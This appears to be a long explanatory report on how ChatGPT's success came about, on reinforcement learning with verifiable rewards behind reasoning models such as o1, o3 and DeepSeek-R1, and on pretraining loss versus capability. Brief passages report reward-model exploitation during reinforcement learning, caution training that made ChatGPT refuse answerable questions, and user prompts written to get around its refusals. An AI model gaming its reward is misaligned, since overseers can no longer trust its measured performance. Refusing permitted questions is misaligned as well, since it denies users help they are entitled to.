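| BIG-Bench Hard (language and logic puzzles) | 73.7 | 67.2 | 70.7 | 70.1 |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 47.0 | – | – | 48.1 |

When given examples in the prompt, the base model came within three points of ChatGPT on MMLU and about one point on HumanEval, and it did better on BIG-Bench Hard. ChatGPT showed a sizeable gain only in school mathematics, of about eight points. The first round of tuning lowered scores, and later rounds recovered most of the loss. Differences of a point or two mean little, because Fu and colleagues measured some scores themselves and took others from published papers. *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* suggests that code-davinci-002,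 the model in the first column, had already had some instruction tuning, although OpenAI listed it as a base model. If so, pretraining alone would account for somewhat less of the performance than the table suggests.

Tests without worked examples are closer to ordinary use. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?*, compared text-davinci-003 with ChatGPT on 20 datasets. For reasoning tasks, they asked each question both directly and with an instruction to think step by step, and the rows below show the better result. The last row comes from the medical test.

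| Task, with no worked examples | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics, %) | 59.5 | 78.9 |
| Keeping track of shuffled objects (%) | 39.7 | 58.7 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (%) | 84.7 | 87.3 |
| Questions about a written dialogue (%) | 75.2 | 76.2 |
| Summarising a chat (ROUGE, overlap with a human summary) | 32.4 | 31.0 |
| Choosing the likelier cause or effect (%) | 93.0 | 82.0 |
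| Keeping track of coin flips (%) | 97.8 | 65.8 |
| Medical licensing exam, Step 1 sample (%) | 51.7 | 64.4 |

ChatGPT scored higher on 13 of the 20 datasets, lower on six and the same on one. It was ahead on all six arithmetic datasets, often by a wide margin, while the other results were mixed. Part of the arithmetic gain may have come after the launch, because Qin and colleagues ran their tests in June 2023 and OpenAI had updated ChatGPT several times by then. This problem does not affect the medical test, which took place two weeks after the launch.

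Human raters saw even less of a difference between ChatGPT and text-davinci-003. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for testing methods that learn from human feedback, reports that raters comparing the two models' answers to single requests preferred ChatGPT's 52.9% of the time, give or take 1.7 points. By contrast, raters had strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size.

*AlpacaFarm* prompted ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters so that length would not sway the raters. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that ChatGPT was often too wordy, partly because its trainers had preferred longer answers. Qin and colleagues found that its summaries averaged 37 words, compared with 20 for summaries written by people.

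### From a million users to over a billion

Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after the launch. Later figures come from OpenAI and mostly count weekly users, so they are not directly comparable with the UBS estimate.

| Date | Users |
|---|---|
| Five days after launch | More than 1 million |
| January 2023 | About 100 million a month (estimate) |
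| 2023, by OpenAI's count | 100 million a week |
| October 2025 | More than 800 million a week |
| Late February 2026 | 900 million a week |
| December 2026 | More than 1.2 billion a week |

The 2023 and 2025 weekly figures are from a talk by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, which Willison (2025) covered in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*. CTV News gives the February 2026 figure and adds that OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion earlier in the year but met stronger competition. The December figure comes from DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report that cites Bloomberg. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* reports that Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion.

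Only the first two rows provide much evidence about the launch itself. OpenAI has since replaced the model behind ChatGPT many times, so growth after 2023 reflects better models as well as habit and publicity.

### The case that the model was better

Supporters of this view can point first to dialogue. A person using text-davinci-003 had to put everything into one prompt and write a new one if the model misread it. With ChatGPT, they could correct the misreading in their next message. Schulman said that ChatGPT more readily works out what users intend and that they "can get to what they want by going back and forth". Nearly all of the benchmarks above score one answer to one request, so they don't measure this gain.

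In Gilson and colleagues' study of medical questions, ChatGPT gave a reason for every answer in the official sample exams, whereas text-davinci-003 often gave only the chosen option. Sometimes text-davinci-003 continued writing the question before answering. After a prompt that ended with the option "G) Delirium", it added "tremens" and invented another option before giving its answer. This tendency to continue a document comes from the base model and had survived instruction tuning and RLHF.

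On reliability, Schulman said that before the launch ChatGPT seemed "a bit more factual and safe" than other models in limited tests. OpenAI's announcement gives an example in which a user asks about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT described how excited Columbus was to be there, while ChatGPT replied that he had died in 1506 and then answered the question as make-believe. OpenAI chose the example, so it shows what the company was aiming for but is weak evidence of how much reliability improved. The same announcement warns that ChatGPT could claim not to know an answer and then give it correctly after a slight change of wording.

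Refusals are harder to classify. ChatGPT turned down many harmful requests, and Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said it had learned to do so from training on human preferences. Refusals make a chatbot easier to offer to the public but do not add to what the model can do. OpenAI noted that training for caution made the model decline some questions it could answer correctly.

ChatGPT also seems to have lost some of the ability to use worked examples in the prompt. *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* reports that it responded to them much less than text-davinci-003 did, as if tuning had traded that skill for the ability to follow a conversation. The post relied on users' experience in the first weeks rather than systematic tests, but its claim fits the scores on BIG-Bench Hard, where the base model with examples stayed ahead.

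Altogether, the evidence points to a clear rise in usable capability, and to little change in capability outside arithmetic.

### The case that access was better

The alternative explanation is that ChatGPT was free, ran on an ordinary web page and required no knowledge of prompting. Text-davinci-003 is the closest thing to a control. It had the same base model, was also trained with RLHF and came out in the same month, and raters could hardly tell its answers from ChatGPT's. Bommarito and Katz (2022), in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, got it to answer 50.3% of the questions correctly in a practice version of the multiple-choice section, where guessing gives 25%, and it reached a passing rate in two subjects. They had to tune both the prompt and the model's settings to get these results. Text-davinci-003 still had no mass audience, and OpenAI had never marketed it to the public.

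OpenAI already had a web page, the Playground, where customers could type prompts for the API models. The fact that ChatGPT was free probably mattered more than its web page. In December 2026, about eleven in twelve users still don't pay for ChatGPT, which has over 100 million paying users out of more than 1.2 billion.

Earlier chatbots are evidence against the view that access alone explains ChatGPT's popularity. Fedus said that there had been so many attempts at a general-purpose chatbot that he thought "the odds were stacked against us", though a private trial had encouraged the team. In August 2022, for example, Meta released BlenderBot 3 on a free public page for adults in the United States, but it never attracted a comparable audience. Meta had built it on OPT, its own model the size of GPT-3. *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* reports that many people who tried OPT thought it was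 bad compared with text-davinci-002. Neither a free chat page nor a strong model had therefore been enough on its own.

This makes it likely that uptake depended on both good conversational answers and free access, and that each mattered far more in combination with the other. It also means that nobody can divide the credit between them. OpenAI introduced the new model, the chat page and the free price on the same day, and it never offered text-davinci-003 free on a chat page, which would have separated the effects. Leike said "we don't understand" when asked about the sudden popularity.

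By March 2023 OpenAI was collecting prompts that users had written to get around ChatGPT's refusals and adding them to its training data. It had never before watched tens of millions of people use one of its language models, and it could now find faults that its own testers had missed.

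## Reasoning models

By 2024 chatbots could hold a conversation, but they still failed at most problems that need many correct steps in a row. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, solved about one problem in ten on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, which solved about three in four. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) produces such models, and one round of it is simple enough to work out by hand.

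### The training loop

OpenAI has published little about its own training. The most detailed public account comes from Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, who describe how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero straight from a base model. The procedure is a loop:

1. The developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics with a known numerical answer or coding tasks with test cases.
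2. The model attempts each problem several times. Each attempt is a chain of thought followed by an answer, and the attempts differ because the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. DeepSeek drew 16 attempts per problem.
3. A program checks the final answers and rewards the correct ones.
4. An update to the weights makes the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less probable.
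5. The updated model attempts the next batch of problems.

DeepSeek made 10,400 updates, each using 512 attempts spread across 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts at a pool of roughly 208,000 problems.

R1-Zero also earned reward for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right tags. The checker ignored the reasoning, so a chain of thought that reached the right answer by luck earned as much as a sound one. For these problems, DeepSeek avoided learned reward models of the kind OpenAI used for InstructGPT, because a model under heavy reinforcement learning exploits their flaws. When DeepSeek later used a learned reward model to make R1 more helpful, the reward rose while R1's results in competitive programming fell.

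The training loop needs fast checking. Epoch AI contrasts a robot arm, which may take minutes to attempt one task, with a program that can check huge numbers of mathematical answers in parallel.

Step 4 uses an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). It compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem. If $G$ attempts earned rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

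$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The algorithm then changes the weights $\theta$ to raise this objective, averaged over problems:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref})\Big], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{old}(o_i \mid q)}$$

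Here $\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$ is the probability that the current model produces attempt $o_i$ for problem $q$, and $\pi_{old}$ is the same probability under the weights that produced the attempt. The ratio $\rho_i$ therefore starts at 1. $J$ rises when $\rho_i$ increases for an attempt with a positive advantage or decreases for one with a negative advantage. The clip function limits how much $J$ can gain in a single round from a large change in one attempt's probability. The last term penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, much like the subtracted term in InstructGPT's training. This penalty was weak, because DeepSeek set $\beta$ to only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 updates.

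### One update on a toy problem

Suppose the problem is 17 × 24 and the model can respond in only three ways. It can multiply 17 by 20 and by 4 and add the results correctly to get 408, slip in the addition and get 398, or guess 418 without calculating. In four attempts, it calculates correctly once, slips once and guesses twice.

The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = 1.73, and each of the others has −0.58.

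Suppose the model stores one adjustable number for each kind of attempt and turns these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The gradient of $J$ for each number is then the sum of the advantages for that kind of attempt, divided by four. A step of size 1 adds this amount to the number.

| Attempt | Probability before | Change to its number | Probability after |
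|---|---|---|---|
| Correct calculation (408) | 25% | +0.43 | 39% |
| Calculation with a slip (398) | 25% | −0.14 | 22% |
| Immediate guess (418) | 50% | −0.29 | 38% |

After one update, the correct calculation has gone from half as likely as the guess to slightly more likely. The attempt with the slip was nearly right, but it has the same advantage as a blind guess because the checker tests only the final answer. In a real model the attempts share billions of weights, so an update that favours writing out partial products here also makes the model more likely to write them out for other multiplications.

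If all four attempts had been wrong, none would have scored above the average and the weights would not have changed. The model can only learn from problems it already solves some of the time. With 16 attempts per batch, a model that solves a problem 10% of the time will succeed at least once in about four batches out of five. At a 1% success rate, that falls to about one batch in seven. This dependence on early successes is relevant to whether reinforcement learning creates ability or brings out ability the model already has.

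### Precursors

Most parts of this loop were public well before o1. In 2021 Google researchers trained models to write intermediate steps in a "scratchpad", which helped them add long numbers and trace short programs. Prompts that asked for step-by-step working followed in 2022, as did STaR, in which a model writes out its reasoning, trains on the attempts that reached the right answer, and repeats the process. STaR is RLVR without the penalty for wrong attempts. In 2023 OpenAI researchers led by Hunter Lightman, who later worked on o1, tried process supervision, in which people mark each step of a solution as right or wrong. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* describes combining language models with the reinforcement learning behind the Go program AlphaGo as a "holy grail" for many leading labs. On the day o1 launched, Jason Rute remarked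 in van Doorn's (2024) discussion thread *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* that the approach was very reminiscent of what already worked for formal theorem proving. The direction therefore did not surprise specialists. The size of the gain was harder to foresee because, as Epoch AI notes, earlier attempts to improve language models' reasoning with explicit search had brought only modest gains.

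### o1: two ways to spend compute

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1 and an early version, o1-preview, with GPT-4o:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt per problem (%) | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers (%) | 13.4 | 56.7 | 83.3 |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (rating) | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| GPQA Diamond, postgraduate science questions (%) | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
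| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects (%) | 88.0 | 92.3 | 90.8 |

The o1 models' gains were largest on problems that have a checkable answer and take many steps. On AIME, o1 reached 93% when OpenAI drew 1,000 answers per problem and used a learned scorer to pick among them. MMLU had little room left for improvement. On some language tasks, human raters did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, found only modest scores on them.

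*o1 a technical primer* argues that o1 searches within its chain of thought, not with a separate search program as some observers expected. In the chain of thought, o1 can try an approach, drop it and start on another.

OpenAI published charts of o1's AIME accuracy against training compute and test-time compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, found a later version with labeled compute axes, which shows that each axis covers a factor of about 100. Over that range, o1's accuracy rose from about 33% to 66% with more reinforcement learning, and from about 20% to 80% with more test-time compute. Each tenfold increase therefore added roughly 16 points for training compute and 30 points for test-time compute. Ord read these values off a chart, so they are approximate, but he found a similar slope for test-time compute in Anthropic's first reasoning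 model and in several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI.

### o3: another factor of ten

OpenAI (2025) released o3 in April 2025 and said it had increased both training compute and test-time reasoning by another order of magnitude. A chart from the launch plots o1 and o3 together on another version of the AIME. Ord reads it as showing accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a ten-thousandfold increase in compute, which is again about 16 points for each factor of ten.

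OpenAI's presenters did not say whether the chart shows total training compute or only the compute used for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that it must be the latter. The weakest version of o1 on the chart scored about 25% on AIME with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, and a model trained with that little compute in total would solve hardly any of the problems.

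o3 solved 98.4% of AIME 2025 problems with a Python interpreter. OpenAI warns against comparing that with scores from models without tools, since a computer makes the exam much easier. OpenAI also reports that outside experts found 20% fewer major errors in o3's work than in o1's on difficult real-world tasks. This improvement is smaller than the contest scores might suggest, but it covers a much wider range of work.

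### DeepSeek-R1: a known base and a known bill

DeepSeek's models allow a cleaner before-and-after comparison because Guo and colleagues specify the starting model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the start of reinforcement learning, it solved 15.6% of AIME 2024 problems. By the end, the resulting model, R1-Zero, solved 77.9%, or 86.7% when the most common answer from several attempts was used. On the hardest level of MATH, another mathematics benchmark, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

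The 15.6% starting point is low because it comes from a base model with a bare template. DeepSeek-V3, the chat model made from the same base with ordinary post-training, scored 39.2%. Relative to that score, the reasoning training roughly doubled accuracy on the AIME.

| Test (% correct unless noted) | DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| Chinese school mathematics olympiad 2024 | 43.2 | 88.1 | 78.8 |
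| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 |
| IF-Eval (following exact format instructions) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |

The Chinese olympiad took place after DeepSeek's pretraining data ended, so R1-Zero can't have memorised its solutions. The gain on software bugs was small because DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks, as checking a bug fix takes a long time.

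R1-Zero wrote hard-to-read chains of reasoning that mixed English and Chinese, and it followed format instructions poorly. For R1, DeepSeek returned to the base model and first trained it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. After a round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek trained the model on about 800,000 examples, including about 600,000 correct solutions the model had written to reasoning problems. A final round of reinforcement learning added learned rewards for helpfulness and safety. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek could add these rewards only once the model's reasoning was solid.

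During R1-Zero's training, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent at first and surged after update 8,000. Guo and colleagues describe an "aha moment" in which the model began to rethink its steps. These changes may have been sudden partly because DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens at update 8,200. Guo and colleagues credit that increase with a jump in both accuracy and the length of attempts.

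DeepSeek rented or owned H800 chips, and it prices them at $2 an hour:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Epoch AI puts the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3 at about $6 million at the same hourly price, so all the reasoning training cost about 5% as much as pretraining the base model. The table excludes staff costs and DeepSeek's preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model. Before DeepSeek published these figures, Epoch AI had estimated the reinforcement learning at about $1 million, or 20% of pretraining, which was three or four times too high. DeepSeek is one of the most open developers, so outside estimates for OpenAI or Anthropic are probably at least as far off.

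### What grew while pretraining stood still

Developers initially spent very little compute on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that until about September 2024 they typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, and cites an estimate that post-training compute could then grow about tenfold every four months. In January 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on reinforcement learning was enough for huge gains.

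The evidence for later models is patchier. Ord relies on a bar chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing firm's blog post, repeats a statement by the coding company Cursor about its model Composer 1.5.

| Model | Reinforcement learning compute | Compared with pretraining | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | Under 10²⁰ FLOP | Under 0.01% | Epoch AI, assuming 10,000 tokens per attempt |
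| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | About 10²³ FLOP | Under 1% | Epoch AI, from Nvidia's chip hours |
| DeepSeek-R1, with R1-Zero | 142,000 H800 hours | About 5% | Guo and colleagues |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Not published | About equal | Ord |
| Composer 1.5 (Cursor) | Not published | More | Digital Applied |

The first two rows understate the compute behind the models' skill, because Microsoft and Nvidia first trained them on reasoning generated by o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The rows leave out the compute that OpenAI and DeepSeek used to develop those two models.

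Test-time compute per answer rose at the same time. Ord compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with its first reasoning model, Sonnet 3.7, which was probably built from Sonnet 3.6. He finds that reinforcement learning gave a noticeable gain with reasoning chains of equal length, and that chains about 30 times as long gave a much larger one. The factor of 30 rests on one pair of models and one benchmark. Epoch AI notes that the original GPT-4 gained little when users simply asked it to think longer, so reinforcement learning is what made the extra tokens useful. *Scaling inference* reports that o3 cost about $3,000 for a single ARC-AGI puzzle at its most expensive setting, and that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year.

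**Paid human data** is harder to measure, and most of the figures come from the press. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to write and grade training material. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% from a year earlier. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models. Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, which would be about $400 million for that period. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports what some specialists earn.

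Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that another supplier, Surge AI, earned about $1.2 billion in 2024. Since o1 appeared only in September of that year, human data must have been a large expense before reasoning models. These revenues also cover conversation data, safety data and model evaluation, so nobody can infer the cost of reasoning training from them. Not all of the money buys good data. Huxiu describes a Chinese order worth 5 million yuan that passed through so many subcontractors that the price per item fell to between 1.5 and 3 yuan, and only the first 5% of the work was done carefully.

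**Training environments** are programs in which a model can act, such as by editing a software project or using a simulated website, and which then grade the result. They extend RLVR beyond problems with a single answer. Huxiu reports that one record of a complicated task done with several tools, which is raw material for environments, is priced at about 10,000 yuan (roughly $1,500). There is no reliable total for spending on the environments themselves. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, and notes that no source gives a separate figure for environments.

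Such environments also use far more compute per attempt than mathematics problems do. Lambert shows figures for a million attempts from one day of a training run at Microsoft AI. The median attempt lasted 7 minutes in mathematics and science, and 93 minutes and 249 rounds of action and response in software engineering.

### What "without new pretraining compute" means

The phrase is accurate for DeepSeek, because V3, R1-Zero and R1 all come from one base model and the reasoning gains needed no further pretraining. For OpenAI, the evidence comes from outside the company. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* states that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use the GPT-4o base model, which would mean that 18 months of progress came from post-training alone. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* calls GPT-4o the likely predecessor of o1 and says that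 o1's gains did not require much more training compute. Epoch AI also thinks that GPT-5 used less total training compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 did better on tasks such as coding and search.

The gains were nearly free only at the very beginning. By Ord's estimate, developers had scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold by November 2025 while at most doubling the total cost of training, which was possible only because they started from so little. Once developers spend as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total cost of training by 5.5.

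Unlike the cost of training, the cost of answering recurs with every request. Ord estimates that the first reasoning models cost about 1% more to train than their base models but about 30 times as much to run at full strength. Comparing o1 with GPT-4o at equal pretraining compute therefore also means comparing a long, expensive answer with a short, cheap one.

The base model was no less important. Guo and colleagues say that the pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, which lets the model produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages in that data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek's base model may have gained some of its skill from OpenAI's earlier training.

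Finally, estimates for a training run leave out the failed runs and trials that led to it. Epoch AI finds that final training runs took a small share of research compute spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. It estimates from press reports of OpenAI's finances that the company spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with $9 billion projected for 2025.

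## Models with the same pretraining loss and different capability

DeepSeek named the base model behind its reasoning models, but outsiders had to infer which base models OpenAI and Anthropic used. Both companies later published the pretraining loss of their models over several years, which allows a more direct comparison. Pachocki released OpenAI's figures from GPT-3.5 onward on 22 November 2026 and proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on loss. Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's figures from Claude 1 onward and argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

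The main evidence in Kaplan's reply is a set of models with nearly equal pretraining loss but very different ability. This loss measures only the base model, so any gap between the finished models must come from post-training, the way the models run, or a difference between the base models that the loss does not capture.

### Equal loss, unequal scores

Kaplan compares the finished models on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each company measured loss on its own text and in its own units, so the OpenAI losses below can't be compared with the Claude losses.

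| Model | Type | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Chat | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | Reasoning | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Chat | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Chat | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Chat | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chat and reasoning | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o1 have about the same pretraining loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on AECI. o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, with a loss only 0.002 lower. The AECI scale is probably close to that of Epoch AI's public index, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on both. On the public index, a rise from 127 to 149 corresponds to an increase in the expected score on the WeirdML benchmark from 19% to 57%.

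GPT-4.5 is a larger model, and its base model predicts the test text clearly better than o3's does, but it scores 12 points lower than o3. Its loss is 0.028 lower than that of GPT-4o, also a chat model, and it scores 10 points higher. At that rate, OpenAI would have had to lower GPT-4o's loss by about 0.043 to match o1 through pretraining alone. The loss of OpenAI's models was falling by about 0.022 a year at the time, so the step from GPT-4o to o1 was equivalent to roughly two years of pretraining progress. This estimate is crude, because the rate comes from a single pair of models and GPT-4.5 may also have had better post-training than GPT-4o.

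### A floor without a ceiling

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's summary of these cases, that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

The lower bound exists because a base model can predict code well only if its weights encode a lot about what programs do, and ordinary post-training turns much of that knowledge into usable capability. After chat training, a base model with a loss of 0.904 scored 127, and one with a loss of 0.876 scored 137. A better base model therefore raises the score a developer can expect from routine post-training.

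Loss gives no upper bound on capability because it contains no information about later training. An observer in the summer of 2024 who treated GPT-4o's score of 127 as the maximum for a loss of 0.904 would have been wrong by 15.5 points within months, and o3 scored higher still. A ceiling inferred from loss applies only to the post-training methods available at the time.

This pattern comes from a small number of models, and a developer could break it. Careless post-training of a very good base model would produce a finished model below the usual floor. If developers had agreed in 2024 not to go below a pretraining loss of 0.89, they would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

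These cases fit both explanations of where the ability came from. Reinforcement learning may have mostly brought out skills already latent in GPT-4o's base model, or it may have taught o3 those skills after pretraining, and the pretraining loss would be the same either way. The comparison is also consistent with Pachocki's view that later methods harness what pretraining builds, which implies only that the same reinforcement learning would achieve more on a better base model. GPT-4.5 can't be used to test this because it did not go through o3's training.

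### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2

The matched cases cover about a year. OpenAI's full curve covers a much longer period, and the loss changed little for most of it. Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely after pretraining, and notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, a second pair of models from different years, also have similar losses.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its public index grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years of data as over the two years before. It places the change in April 2024 and says that this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning. The match is loose, since OpenAI announced o1 five months later. Cotra and Denain fit OpenAI's pretraining loss with a single slow slope from 2022 until February 2026. If better pretraining had caused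 the acceleration in capability, the loss should have started to fall faster around April 2024.

The mismatch reversed in 2026, when the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster but the capability index did not speed up as much. Either loss or capability can therefore improve faster without a matching change in the other.

OpenAI's pretraining may have improved even though its loss stayed flat, because a developer with better data and methods can reach the same loss with fewer FLOP. The saved compute can then go to reinforcement learning or longer answers. Kaplan argues that algorithmic progress has been so fast that total training compute is a much weaker indicator of a model's ability than its loss. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said on the same day that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Raschka would like OpenAI's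 chart redrawn with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without that information, outsiders can tell that the base models of 2023 and 2025 predicted code about equally well, but not how much compute each one took.

Anthropic's pretraining loss at first fell more steadily than OpenAI's, from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. It then stayed at 0.279 through the next two Sonnets, until February 2025. Because Anthropic's pretraining kept improving between generations, post-training probably accounts for a smaller share of its progress over these years than of OpenAI's.

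### Weak points in the loss figures

Both companies measure loss on their own code. Other people's copies of private code are unlikely to be in the training data, but code is only one kind of text. Ord objects that recent models train with more emphasis on code, so their loss on code may improve faster than their general ability to predict text. This bias would exaggerate progress, so it can't explain why OpenAI's loss barely moved between 2023 and 2025. If the share of code was already rising in those years, the lack of movement is more striking. However, a test on code alone could miss an improvement in predicting mathematics or science.

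The tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, is a more serious problem for the long comparison. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and GPT-4o moved to the newer o200k. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for the change. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the text is cut into. If the negative logarithms for a file add up to 900 and the old tokenizer cuts the file into 1,000 tokens, the loss is 0.900. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into 950 tokens and the total stays at 900, the loss rises to 0.947, although the model predicts the file equally well.

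In this invented example, the apparent setback of 0.047 would cancel two years of progress at OpenAI's earlier pace. If o200k does cut code into fewer tokens and OpenAI did not correct for this, the change of tokenizer hides some real improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and explains part of the flat stretch in the chart. This problem does not affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3 as long as all three use the same tokenizer, which they would if OpenAI built them on one base model.

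OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out set is small. Testing every model on the same text removes some noise, but a difference of 0.002 between o1 and o3 may still mean nothing. Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts it is possible.

Averaging the loss over tokens can also hide differences in capability. Most tokens in a program, such as closing brackets and repeated variable names, are easy to predict, and only a few depend on working out what the program should do. Suppose one token in every thousand is hard, and a better base model raises its probability from 10% to 50%. The loss on that token falls from 2.30 to 0.69, but the average over the thousand tokens falls by only 0.0016. The 0.002 gap in loss between GPT-4o and o3 could therefore reflect a real difference in latent ability.

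Differences in training procedure can also change the loss without changing what the finished model can do. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists several ways to do this from Kaplan's argument against a loss limit. A developer could change how the weight updates shrink near the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training text. Customers do not pay for low pretraining loss, so a company gives up almost nothing by making it worse. No limit existed when OpenAI and Anthropic trained the models in the table, so neither had a reason to distort its figures on purpose, but ordinary changes in training procedure between generations could still have affected them.

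### An independent check

Ivanov avoids several of these problems by using models with downloadable weights, for which anyone can compute the loss. Ivanov measures the loss of the base models behind 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The test data consists of code, web text and a mixture of other data, all of it newer than anything the models trained on. Ivanov adjusts the losses so they don't depend on the tokenizer, then fits a linear formula that predicts a model's score on the public index from its release date and the loss of its base model. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores.

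With loss held constant, the score rises by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (52%, interval 35% to 75%) came without any improvement in loss. The result hardly changes with the kind of text Ivanov uses, which weakens Ord's objection about code, at least for open models.

Ivanov's 52% is much lower than the near-total share that Mowshowitz infers from OpenAI's curve, but the two estimates cover different things. Ivanov's sample contains only reasoning models, so the 52% leaves out the step from chat model to reasoning model, which the comparison of GPT-4o and o1 includes. The open models in the sample also came out while pretraining was improving again. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models such as OpenAI's.

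### Weak points in the capability scores

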